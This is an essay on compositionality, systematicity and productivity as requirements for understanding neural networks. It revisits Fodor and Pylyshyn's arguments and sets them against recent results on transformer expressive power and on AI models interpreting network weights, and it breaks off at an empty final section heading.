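# Compositionality and Systematicity as Requirements for Understanding Learned Models

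## What compositionality, systematicity and productivity mean

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. An ability is systematic if understanding one thing brings understanding of its structural variants, and productive if finite means are enough to understand unboundedly many things. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic and productive, that only representations with reusable parts explain this, and that neural networks lack such parts. Some writers on explainable AI, the field that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems do, have since concluded that nobody can understand a network's decisions unless the network has such parts.

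### What a learned model is

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. Take a small one that plays the video game Breakout, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from falling off the board. The input is a list of zeros and ones that records which kind of object stands on which square. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curve. In symbols, the layer computes

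h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the input, W the table of weights, b the list of constants and σ the curve. The result, h, is a hidden vector: a list of numbers, one per unit, that is neither the input nor the output. A second layer does the same to the hidden vector of the first, and the output is a score for each possible move. Large language models contain more kinds of layer and vastly more weights, but they too turn an input into hidden vectors and hidden vectors into an output.

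A training procedure sets a network's weights by adjusting them little by little in whatever direction improves the results, so nobody chooses them directly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

The list of weights describes the model completely, since anyone with the list and the wiring diagram could, given enough time, compute every output. But reading the list explains almost nothing. Suppose the weight from input 212 to unit 17 is 0.08. Its effect depends on the other inputs to unit 17 and on what the later layers do with the unit's output, so the weight has no fixed meaning that a reader could look up. Whole units are not much easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe how a single unit often responds strongly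 to several concepts that, to a human, seem unrelated.

Frontier AI models can now extract some information from a network's raw weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of four small game-playing networks, and both models named the right game every time. Most of the information came from the first layer, whose weights show where things are on the board. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed how the game worked. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus 5.5 did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, then guessed what they meant based on familiar datasets. It mistook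 a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs.

Breakout networks that Astra writes by choosing the weights itself are an exception. In the first layer of one such network, two units track which way the ball is moving and four predict the column where it will land; the second layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked two AI models to translate this network back into an ordinary program without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. So weights can be readable when the network's author gave each part a specific function. But only 815 of this network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, whereas training typically leaves nearly all of them in use, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the readability comes from the parts and how much from the sparseness.

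### Compositionality

Arithmetic is a clear example of compositionality. The expression (2 + 3) × 4 stands for 20. To work this out, a reader needs to know what the numerals stand for, what the two signs do, and how the brackets group the parts. Who wrote the expression, and where, makes no difference. The value depends on the structure as well as the parts, so moving the brackets to get 2 + (3 × 4) changes it to 14.

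Philosophers often name the principle after the logician Gottlob Frege, although, according to Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Frege never actually formulated it and his student Rudolf Carnap was the first to do so. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), it reads:

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

The e's are expressions. F is a rule of grammar that builds a larger expression out of them, m assigns each expression its meaning, and G is the corresponding operation on their meanings. For sums, F takes the numerals "2" and "3" and produces "2 + 3", while G is addition, so m("2 + 3") = m("2") + m("3") = 5. The equation must hold for every expression F can build, with the same G each time.

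G operates only on meanings. The rest of the calculation uses only the value of "2 + 3", so replacing "2 + 3" with "1 + 4" doesn't change the total, because both equal 5. We can test for this property by replacing a word in an expression with a synonym, which should leave the expression's meaning unchanged.

Idioms are a problem for the principle of compositionality. "Bucket" and "pail" mean much the same, but "kick the pail" doesn't mean "die". Fodor and Pylyshyn use this idiom too, pointing out that knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with the phrase. A linguist can save the principle by entering "kick the bucket" in the dictionary as a single item with no meaningful parts, but this doesn't work for every idiom. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, mention "pull strings", which can be changed to "pull legal strings". Here "legal" modifies "strings" in the usual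 way, even though "strings" doesn't have its usual meaning.

The dictionary trick also shows that the bare principle rules out very little. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that we could treat every English sentence as a single item and list its meaning without violating the principle, even though no sentence's meaning would be built from parts. Similarly, the logician Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that we can make any assignment of meanings compositional if we may replace the rules of grammar at will and some mechanical procedure can list the expressions. Calling a system compositional therefore says almost nothing unless we also specify what its parts are and what each contributes.

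Fodor and Pylyshyn's version of compositionality requires a word to make approximately the same contribution to every expression in which it occurs. A constituent is a part that can recur in other representations with the same content. The dispute over neural networks is mostly about whether they have constituents.

### Productivity and systematicity

Productivity is the capacity to handle an unlimited number of cases with finite knowledge. A child who has learned ten digits and a procedure for adding can work out 7,403 + 58,126, a sum she has almost certainly never seen. She would eventually run out of paper or patience, but her knowledge of addition applies to sums of any size.

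The standard example of systematicity comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn. One does not meet native English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A traveller with a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise how to ask where the station is without knowing how to ask anything else, because each line has to be learned separately. Vocabulary, unlike grammar, is also learned item by item, so someone can know the word "cat" for years without learning what "deciduous conifer" means.

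Compositionality would explain both abilities, but it is distinct from them, and the structure of a language doesn't determine how its speakers process it. Russin and colleagues recall a toy language devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates form a hundred sentences, each attributing one property to one named thing. One speaker knows the twenty words and the rule for joining them, while another has memorised all hundred sentences with their meanings. No conversation limited to those sentences will tell the two speakers apart. Evans proposed teaching both of them a new name in a single sentence and seeing who understands the other nine sentences in which the name can now appear.

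This tests behavioural systematicity, which is the ability to produce correct outputs on new combinations of familiar parts. It is meant to reveal representational systematicity, in which internal codes reuse the same parts in the same way across combinations. Inferring such codes from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation and could be wrong. Speakers also may not use the structure a linguist finds. Nefdt and Potts note that "Better late than never" can be analysed word by word, but people may well retrieve it whole.

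### Classical systems and connectionist networks

To illustrate the two kinds of system they compare, Fodor and Pylyshyn describe two simple machines that infer A from A&B ("A and B").

A classical system has structured symbols as its representations, and its operations depend on that structure. For example, a machine might write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. Given A&B it writes A, and given (A or B)&C it writes "A or B". The rule applies to the shape of the expression, however complicated the pieces. A device that stored structured symbols but whose operations ignored their structure would not be classical.

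The other machine is a connectionist network, a system of simple units joined by weighted connections. It has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A", so that exciting the first excites the second. It reaches the same conclusion as the tape machine. But the expression A&B on the tape literally contains the expression A, whereas the node for A&B is only connected to the node for A and does not contain it. To also infer C from C&D, the network needs another pair of nodes and another connection, and having the first pair does not guarantee that it has these.

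Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that this is a caricature, but they thought it was accurate about what mattered. In the connectionist models of the 1980s, each unit did little more than sum its weighted inputs and change its state accordingly. The weights were the network's only lasting memory, and learning adjusted them until the network's behaviour matched the statistics of its training. Today's networks descend from these models and still learn by adjusting weights.

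They thought that spreading each node over many units would not help. A pattern of activity across a hundred units has a hundred parts, but constituents must themselves mean something, and a single unit in the pattern need not represent anything. They did allow that a network could implement a classical system, much as circuits implement a program, but they would then regard the classical description as the psychology and the network as the hardware. Their case rested on how connectionists described their own models. Whether training nevertheless produces constituents inside hidden vectors, in some form that no one designed, is an empirical question.

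### The model, the explanation and the person

The label "A&B" is a complex expression with "A" as a part, but the node it labels has no meaningful parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn warn against confusing the label with the node, because changing the labels doesn't affect how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on a classical machine's tape changes what the machine does. The labels are there only to help people read the diagram. We can therefore give a compositional description of something that is not compositional, so we have to ask what a requirement of compositionality applies to.

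Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application, and an analyst explains that the applicant's income was low and her debts were high. One question is whether the model's hidden vectors include a constituent for low income that has the same content in the representation of every low-income applicant. Another is whether the explanation is compositional, which it clearly is, since it is an English sentence that joins two clauses with "and". A third is whether the loan officer who reads the explanation can use it to work out what the network would do with an applicant who has the same income and no debts. She may only have memorized the sentence, as a traveller memorizes a line from a phrase book, and be able to do nothing with it except repeat it to the applicant.

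These questions can have different answers. The analyst's sentence would have the same grammar even if the network had no constituent for income. A network might also have constituents that are of no use to the loan officer. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they stress that such a unit need not have a natural description in human terms. A model made entirely of such units could be fully compositional without her being able to understand it.

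Fodor and Pylyshyn's thesis is about the human mind as the thing to be modelled, specifically the states in which it represents the world and the processes that operate on those states. They do not discuss what someone else would need to know to understand such a mind. To derive a claim about explanations from their thesis, one has to add that the parts of a good explanation must correspond to parts of the model. A claim about people also requires the assumption that a person understands a model only by grasping such an explanation in a way that lets her recombine its parts.

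Neither addition is obvious. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves remark that the world has causal structure at many levels, from quarks to galaxies, and that the scientific account of one level may be quite different from the account of the next. If that is also true of networks, an explanation could accurately describe what a model does without having a part for each part of the hidden vectors. Anyone who thinks networks are an exception needs to argue for it, and the 1988 paper does not contain such an argument.

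## The productivity argument

The traditional case for constituents starts from productivity. Fodor and Pylyshyn present it as an argument about any rich system of representation, and for thought it runs as follows:

1. If we set aside limits of time, memory and attention, a person can think indefinitely many different thoughts.
2. She does this by finite means.
3. Finite means can yield unboundedly many representations only through rules that build representations out of simpler ones and that apply again to their own results.
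4. So mental representations have meaningful parts.
5. Connectionist networks have no representations with meaningful parts, so the mind is not a connectionist network.

Rules of the kind in premise 3 are recursive, meaning that they can apply to their own output. Suppose a language has one basic sentence, "it is raining", and one rule, which puts "Mary believes that" in front of any sentence. The language then contains "Mary believes that it is raining", "Mary believes that Mary believes that it is raining", and so on without end. The meanings can be built up in the same way. If B turns a proposition into the proposition that Mary believes it, then a sentence with n copies of the phrase means B applied n times to the proposition that it is raining. Anyone who knows the basic sentence and the rule can therefore work out the meaning of every sentence in the language, while a memorised list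 would cover only finitely many.

Fodor and Pylyshyn credit the productivity argument to the linguist Noam Chomsky. According to Russin and colleagues, Frege had already written in 1914 that we understand sentences we have never heard because we can construct their sense from parts that correspond to words. Chomsky treated formal grammars, which logicians had developed for artificial languages, as theories of what ordinary speakers know. This put him at odds with the behaviourists, who explained speech by learned associations between stimulus and response and so struggled to explain how anyone understands a new sentence. Chomsky was mainly interested in syntax, though, and he later expressed some doubt that natural languages are compositional. Others, such as the logician Richard Montague, extended the approach to meaning.

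### Competence and performance

Nobody has ever understood more than a finite number of sentences. Premise 1 therefore relies on Chomsky's distinction between competence (what a speaker knows about her language) and performance (what she does with it on a particular occasion).

Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for the distinction is that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. Someone who can't multiply 487 by 36 in her head may easily get 17,532 on paper. Writing down the steps relieves her memory without teaching her anything about multiplication, so she must already have known the method. If she had instead memorised a table of products, paper would not help her with products missing from the table.

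This is good evidence that competence exceeds performance, but it doesn't show that competence is unlimited. A speaker whose knowledge of grammar covered only sentences of up to a million words would also benefit from pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that no a priori argument can settle the matter, and say that the test of an idealization is whether it leads to successful science, as they think this one has in linguistics and in theories of reasoning. They also mention a version of the argument that doesn't assume infinity. In this version, we look for the theory that captures the most regularities with the fewest independent principles, and unboundedness is a consequence. For instance, a grammar in which "and" joins any two sentences would need another rule to forbid the fifty-first "and", and that rule wouldn't explain anything about how people talk.

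### The memory argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from the way machines store information. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, has a finite table of rules and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads a square, then follows the table to write a symbol there, move left or right, and change its state. If the table describes column addition, the machine can add numbers with five digits or five thousand digits. When it needs more memory, an engineer can add tape without changing the table.

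A finite-state automaton has no tape, so its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Adding memory means adding states, each with its own rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn put connectionist networks in this class. Adding one unit to a fully connected network of a hundred requires choosing at least a hundred new weights, and the result is a different machine. They conclude that connectionist architectures "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory", and so cannot be productive.

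The productivity argument requires a theory that separates what a person knows from the memory she has available, so that her memory can change while her knowledge stays the same, as seems to happen when she uses pencil and paper. It doesn't require the ability to add memory at will, which brains don't have either.

In theory, a network can gain memory without adding units. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) cites a 1992 result by Siegelmann and Sontag that recurrent networks, which feed their hidden vector back into themselves at the next step, can simulate Turing machines if they have unlimited time and numerical precision. A number with unlimited digits can store a tape of any length. But no physical unit has unlimited digits, so this result hardly answers an argument about how minds or real machines work.

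### Centre-embedded sentences

Connectionists mostly rejected premise 1 instead. In the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland denied that unbounded recursion is essential to human thought. They gave the example "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical and means that the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man, and the man moved. A recursive parsing program of the time would have handled this sentence easily, but people struggle to understand it. Rumelhart and McClelland inferred that a theory of human language doesn't need a flawless mechanism for embedding clauses.

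Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a classical theory would predict this. In a centre-embedded sentence each clause interrupts another, so a reader has to remember "the man" and "the boy" until their verbs arrive, and soon runs out of memory. Recursion on its own isn't hard. Children easily follow a sentence about a dog that went after "the cat that ate the rat that lived in the house that Jack built". It has more embedded clauses than the other sentence, but they branch to the right, so each is nearly complete when the next begins. To refute productivity, Rumelhart and McClelland would need to show that people can't parse any recursive structures.

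Perhaps people understand "the house that Jack built" without recursion, by dealing with each phrase in its local context, as McClelland and Alan Kawamoto roughly suggested in the same collection. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer with a question that begins "Where did the man" and ends "say that he was going to move to?" In between, three relative clauses tell us that the man has a cat, which chased a rat, which scared a girl. The first word of the question belongs with the last two, yet the question is easy to understand, so local context does seem insufficient. But all these sentences are short, and a system with a generous fixed limit could parse every one of them.

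Fodor and Pylyshyn read Rumelhart and McClelland as agreeing that networks could model truly recursive abilities only by implementing a classical machine. But Rumelhart and McClelland didn't think people had such abilities.

### Networks that write things down

The memory argument was reasonable for the networks of 1988, but it does not fit the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes hidden vectors for each. Its attention mechanism lets each position use information from earlier positions. The transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a longer text produces more hidden vectors but needs no new weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, therefore do not count input length among a transformer's parameters.

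The model can also write intermediate tokens in a chain of thought, which join the context and serve as input for the next step. To add 7,403 and 58,126, it can write down the result for each column, with any carry, before it gives the total, much as a person does with pencil and paper.

How much these steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for inputs of length n:

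| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems a Turing machine can solve with about log n squares of working memory |
| About n | Every pattern that a finite-state automaton can recognise, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

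A transformer that answers without intermediate steps passes a long input through the same number of layers as a short one, so it can't carry out a longer sequence of operations on a harder case. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, it can't determine in general whether one station is reachable from another in a network of one-way lines. A transformer can do this with enough intermediate steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

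The proofs use the generated tokens as a record of the tape. Each token encodes what the simulated machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's position, finds the machine's last visit to that square, and reads the symbol written then. The transformer never erases old entries, but it needs only the most recent one for each square.

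### One machine or many

These theorems rest on idealizations, some of which bring back the memory argument. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the transformer's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length, because the transformer must tell more positions apart as the text gets longer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps precision low, but the number of layers and the size of the hidden vectors then have to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. This growth is slow, since each doubling of the steps adds about the same small amount, but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to having to enlarge the network.

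Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, make this objection to most of the literature. A single Turing machine handles inputs of every length. But a proof that needs higher precision or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) for longer inputs describes a family of different models, rather than a single model that someone could deploy.

Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) gives the construction that comes closest to adding tape. Their transformer has a fixed number of parameters at a fixed precision, and only its context window grows. It uses the window as a queue, reading the oldest symbol and writing a new one at the end, so it repeatedly cycles through the tape's contents. A window of a given length provides the same computational power as a tape of that length, up to a constant factor. Apart from the window's length,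 only the code that marks the distance between two tokens changes, and an explicit formula supplies it for each length. Cui and colleagues still classify this as a family of models. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, it seems to me fairly equivalent to adding tape, since the rest of the program stays the same.

Deployed models have a fixed context window, so what the system can compute depends on how it handles text that outgrows the window. Cui and colleagues show that if the model replaces older text with a summary, as many coding assistants do, the whole system is only a finite-state automaton and can't check binary addition for numbers of every length. This is because a fixed window has finitely many possible contents. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, that number is a 1 followed by a million zeros, so the limit is real but very remote. If the system can instead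 read from and write to an external memory, it can compute anything a Turing machine can. Cui and colleagues caution that if the surrounding software can run arbitrary programs, the system has this power regardless of what the transformer is like.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without limiting the window. They prove that no single transformer of finite precision can do arithmetic at every length, even with a chain of thought, because its position codes eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. If a transformer has L layers, changing one token in a text of length n changes its output scores by at most

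C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the transformer. With three layers, the fraction falls from about 0.048 at a thousand tokens to 0.00019 at a million. But changing one digit of a long sum changes the answer, so at some point the transformer must choose different tokens on the basis of almost identical scores. Qiao and colleagues then show that finite-precision transformers with a memory module and simple tools can match any Turing machine.

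The bound assumes that attention works the same way at every length. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the bound by multiplying the attention scores by log n, which keeps attention sharp in long texts. It also proves that an idealized learning procedure, given examples up to some sufficient length, would find a transformer that works at all lengths. Most of the other theorems only prove that suitable weights exist. This does not imply that a transformer effectively learns them, as *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) acknowledges about its own construction. Researchers have to find out by testing trained models on longer inputs.

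So Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong that networks by their nature cannot have an expandable memory. Premise 3 holds up better. These transformers get their unbounded capacity by writing symbols in sequence and operating on them by rule. The context serves as the tape, and the network replaces the table of rules. That looks like a network implementing a classical machine, but the reusable parts are the tokens, and the hidden vectors that produce them may or may not have parts of their own.

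### A weaker premise

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the productivity argument was sound, but they did not rest their case on it. People only produce and understand finitely many sentences, so a connectionist who believes human abilities are inherently finite can reject premise 1, and no observation will force her to accept it. They therefore treated the argument's status as "moot" and turned to systematicity, which they thought supports the same conclusion from a weaker premise. We don't need to imagine unlimited time or memory to see that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". A larger memory wouldn't explain this either, since both sentences are four words long.

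## The systematicity argument

As Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, a phrase book is a bad model of language even if we ignore that it is finite, because someone can learn any page of it without learning the rest. Native speakers don't have such gaps in their knowledge of their language, and grammar explains why. Suppose a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase always make a sentence, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and anyone who has mastered the rule has mastered all four. If sentences had no parts, understanding "John loves the girl" would help someone understand "the girl loves John" no more than understanding "rabbit" helps them understand "tree".

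Fodor and Pylyshyn then reason about thought in the same way:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for a great many other pairs of thoughts.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. To think a thought is to be in a state that represents something.
4. If the two representations consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, then whoever can form one can form the other.
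5. Nobody has a better explanation.
6. So mental representations have constituents, and the mind is not a connectionist network.

Connectionists accepted premise 3, since they also took the states of their networks to represent things. Fodor and Pylyshyn support premise 1 mostly with evidence from language, together with the assumption that understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses. They call a mind without such connections "punctate". It might be able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and nothing else. They claim that no such minds exist.

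They say that the abilities in premise 1 are "intrinsically connected". Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, takes this to mean that a person who lacked either ability would also lack the other. Not all similar thoughts depend on each other like this, since someone who has never heard of Mary can still think that John loves John. But if a person can no longer think that John loves Mary, then on the classical account she may have lost the concept of John, of Mary or of loving, or the construction that joins them. Any of these losses would also leave her unable to think that Mary loves John.

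### Animals without language

A connectionist might accept premise 1 for people and attribute it to their having a language. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that other animals would then often have very strange gaps in what they can represent. An animal might be able to represent aRb (a stands in relation R to b) but not bRa. We could teach it to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They are willing to bet that animals are not usually like this, though they cite no experiment. They allow for exceptions, such as the shape of a predator or the song of the animal's own species, which an animal may well represent as an unanalysed whole.

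Several researchers have since proposed that human thought gets its systematicity from language. Aizawa objects that thought could not then expand as quickly as language. In a language with ten names and ten transitive verbs, an eleventh name creates 210 new sentences of the form "John loves Mary". A speaker whose language had reusable parts could immediately parse them all, but if her thoughts had no such parts, nothing would ensure that she could think what the sentences mean.

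### Why a complete list is not an explanation

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a group of minds whose language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store this language is probably a lookup table with four entries, and a mind with such a table would never make a mistake. But if every mind in the group has all four sentences, the table doesn't explain why, because a lookup table could just as easily have three entries.

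We can count the possibilities. A list can contain any selection of the four sentences, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible repertoires. Four of them have exactly three sentences, and eight include one of aRb and bRa without the other. Now take a mind that builds its sentences out of a, b and R, using a rule that allows either name on either side of R. Its repertoire depends on which parts it has:

| Parts | Sentences |
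|---|---|
| R, a and b | aRa, aRb, bRa, bRb |
| R and a | aRa |
| R and b | bRb |
| No R, or neither name | None |

Constituents explain systematicity and a list of sentences does not, because a list can contain exactly three sentences, or aRb without bRa, while no combination of constituents gives either result.

Goodale and Mascarenhas add that a brain might nevertheless store the four sentences as a list. They think we would still need a description in terms of a, b and R to state and explain the pattern. That is plausible only if the parts had some role in producing the list. If a learner had compiled the list by combining a, b and R, for instance, we would know why it was complete, but we would not find the parts by inspecting it.

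A connectionist could try to give the representations some structure by using features. In a proposal by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss, a feature can stand for an individual in a role. The thought that John loves the girl would activate the features John-as-agent, loves and the-girl-as-patient. The thought that the girl loves John would activate loves and two different features, the-girl-as-agent and John-as-patient. "John" appears in the labels for both thoughts, but the features themselves have no parts, so John-as-agent is no closer to John-as-patient than to an unrelated feature such as has-a-handle.

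These features are partly reusable, since John-as-agent can also help represent John loving Mary or Bill. But a mind with only John-as-agent and the-girl-as-patient could think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. So if researchers found a unit in a trained network that was active whenever John was the agent, they would have found something that recurs across sentences, but not yet a constituent for John.

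### Constant meanings and coherent inferences

Fodor and Pylyshyn require each word to contribute about the same meaning to every sentence it appears in. Without this requirement, which is part of their version of compositionality, shared parts would not explain systematicity. They also use it to explain why the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand others related in meaning. Someone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", but may not understand "quarks are made of gluons".

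Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that nobody knows exactly how compositional English is, but they think people often mistake other differences for differences in meaning. A good book is good to read and a good fight is fun to watch, but "good" may mean the same thing in both cases, roughly that something satisfies our interest in things of its kind. This would explain why we can know that a good flurg satisfies the relevant interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is.

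The connectionist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a symbol's meanings in different contexts need only resemble one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer with an inference:

Turtles are slower than rabbits.
Rabbits are slower than Ferraris.
So turtles are slower than Ferraris.

If "slower than" refers to one relation in the first premise and a merely similar one in the second, the conclusion may not follow, even if both relations are transitive. A relation is transitive if it holds from a to c whenever it holds from a to b and from b to c. "Slower than" and "furrier than" are both transitive, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" don't imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

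Inference is also systematic. A person who infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" will also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". On the classical account, one rule for conjunctions covers both inferences. A network with a separate connection for each inference could simplify premises with three or five conjuncts but not those with two or four, or only premises that it acquired on a particular day. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that we don't find minds with gaps like these, except when a premise is too long to handle.

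### Explain systematicity or implement a classical system

A connectionist can choose to build only networks that have a node for bRa whenever they have one for aRb. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this, but ask what mechanism ensures the same pairing in nature. In a later paper that Aizawa quotes, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin point out that one could just as easily wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents zSq, an unrelated fact.

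Evolution may well have produced our systematicity, but probably by producing an architecture that guarantees it. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, imagines an insect that can think only that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Evolution could have given every such insect a separate node for each of these four thoughts, which would explain without constituents why no insect has only three of them. Lormand doubts that this explanation extends to people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that differ from person to person and are not all innate.

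Other philosophers say that systematicity needs no explanation, because we wouldn't count a state as the thought that John loves Mary unless the person who had it could also think that Mary loves John. Lormand replies by defining a "pseudothought" as a state that is just like a thought except that it lacks these connections to related thoughts. We can then ask why people have so many thoughts and no pseudothoughts, which restates the original question.

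Training can fit a network's weights to a set of examples whether or not the set has gaps. So although training is today's obvious candidate for a mechanism that produces systematicity, we can't tell whether a network is systematic just from knowing that it learned its weights.

*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes the challenge as a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it with a network that implements a classical system, they have not offered an alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a theory of implementation might constrain psychology no more than biophysics does. Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma with tensor products, which he argued could explain systematicity without being classical.

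Under the second option, a network implements a classical system. This would have given connectionism a lesser role than its supporters wanted in 1988, but it would help someone trying to understand a trained network, because the network would have an accurate description in terms of symbols and rules, even if that description were hard to find.

### Can a compositional system have gaps?

In earlier work, Aizawa turned the argument against classical systems. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) details his example of a Turing machine that writes sentences using the names John, Mary and Jane. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names swapped. The machine is compositional, because each word means the same wherever it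 occurs and the meaning of each sentence depends only on its words and their arrangement. Yet it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

A classical theorist could add that the mind's grammar has no such restrictions, but Aizawa thinks this would be ad hoc, like an assumption in Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who had everything circling the Earth, could explain this only by stipulating that the circles carrying the two planets stay in line with the Sun. In Copernicus's system, it follows from both planets orbiting closer to the Sun than the Earth does. According to Aizawa, connectionists and classical theorists both, like Ptolemy, need an extra assumption that their basic theory gives no reason to expect.

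As Eponon and colleagues explain, a recursive grammar guarantees that a system which can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, the negation of that negation, and so on. This is a kind of systematicity, but it doesn't guarantee that a system which can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John".

Goodale and Mascarenhas, who also tested a trained network for systematic behaviour, reply that classical systems are systematic by default, because the simplest rule lets any name fill any position. Blocking some of the sentences would take a more complicated rule that sorts names into classes and restricts each class to certain positions, and that rule would need some justification. A list of sentences can leave some out without an extra rule.

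The default argument is a reasonable reply, but it is weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that punctate minds can't happen. It shows only that a classical mind with gaps would be more complicated than one without. Much of its explanation also depends on the rule for combining constituents being general. Finding constituents for John, Mary and loving inside a trained network would therefore not show that the network can represent every combination of them. We would also have to know how it combines them.

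### A repair from category theory

Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, agree with Aizawa that neither side has explained systematicity. They look for a theory that implies it without extra assumptions, and they take this theory from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them.

Let N be the set {John, Mary}. The product N × N is the set of all ordered pairs of names, together with a map p₁ that returns the first member of a pair and a map p₂ that returns the second. Let Z be the set of sentences that a system receives, and let "agent" and "patient" be maps that take each sentence to the person who loves and the person who is loved. Then there is exactly one map u from Z to N × N such that, for every sentence z,

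p₁(u(z)) = agent(z) and p₂(u(z)) = patient(z)

This map sends "John loves Mary" to (John, Mary) and "Mary loves John" to (Mary, John). A system that encoded both sentences as (John, Mary) would get the agent of the second wrong, so the equations rule it out. The mind could instead put the patient first, but it would then have to do so for every sentence.

This result relies on an adjunction, which consists of two constructions linked so that a map like u always exists and is unique. Here, one construction turns a set N into the pair (N, N), and the other turns a pair of sets into their product. Phillips and Wilson conclude that if the mind's architecture includes this adjunction, then a mind that can represent "John loves Mary" and identify the lover must be able to do the same for "Mary loves John".

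However, the map is unique only relative to a set of sentences. If Z contained just three of the four sentences, there would still be exactly one map that satisfies the equations for those three. The fourth sentence is included because the product contains every pair, and because John and Mary belong to the same set whether they love or are loved. Phillips and Wilson acknowledge that this second assumption is part of the explanation, but they don't consider it ad hoc, since in category theory every element has to belong to some object. They also suggest that restricted products could describe areas in which people can handle only some combinations. But if the theory allows both full and restricted products, we still need to know why the mind uses a full one for loving. That is very close to Aizawa's question about grammars, so the repair seems to shift the problem from grammars to products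 more than it solves it.

### How systematic people are

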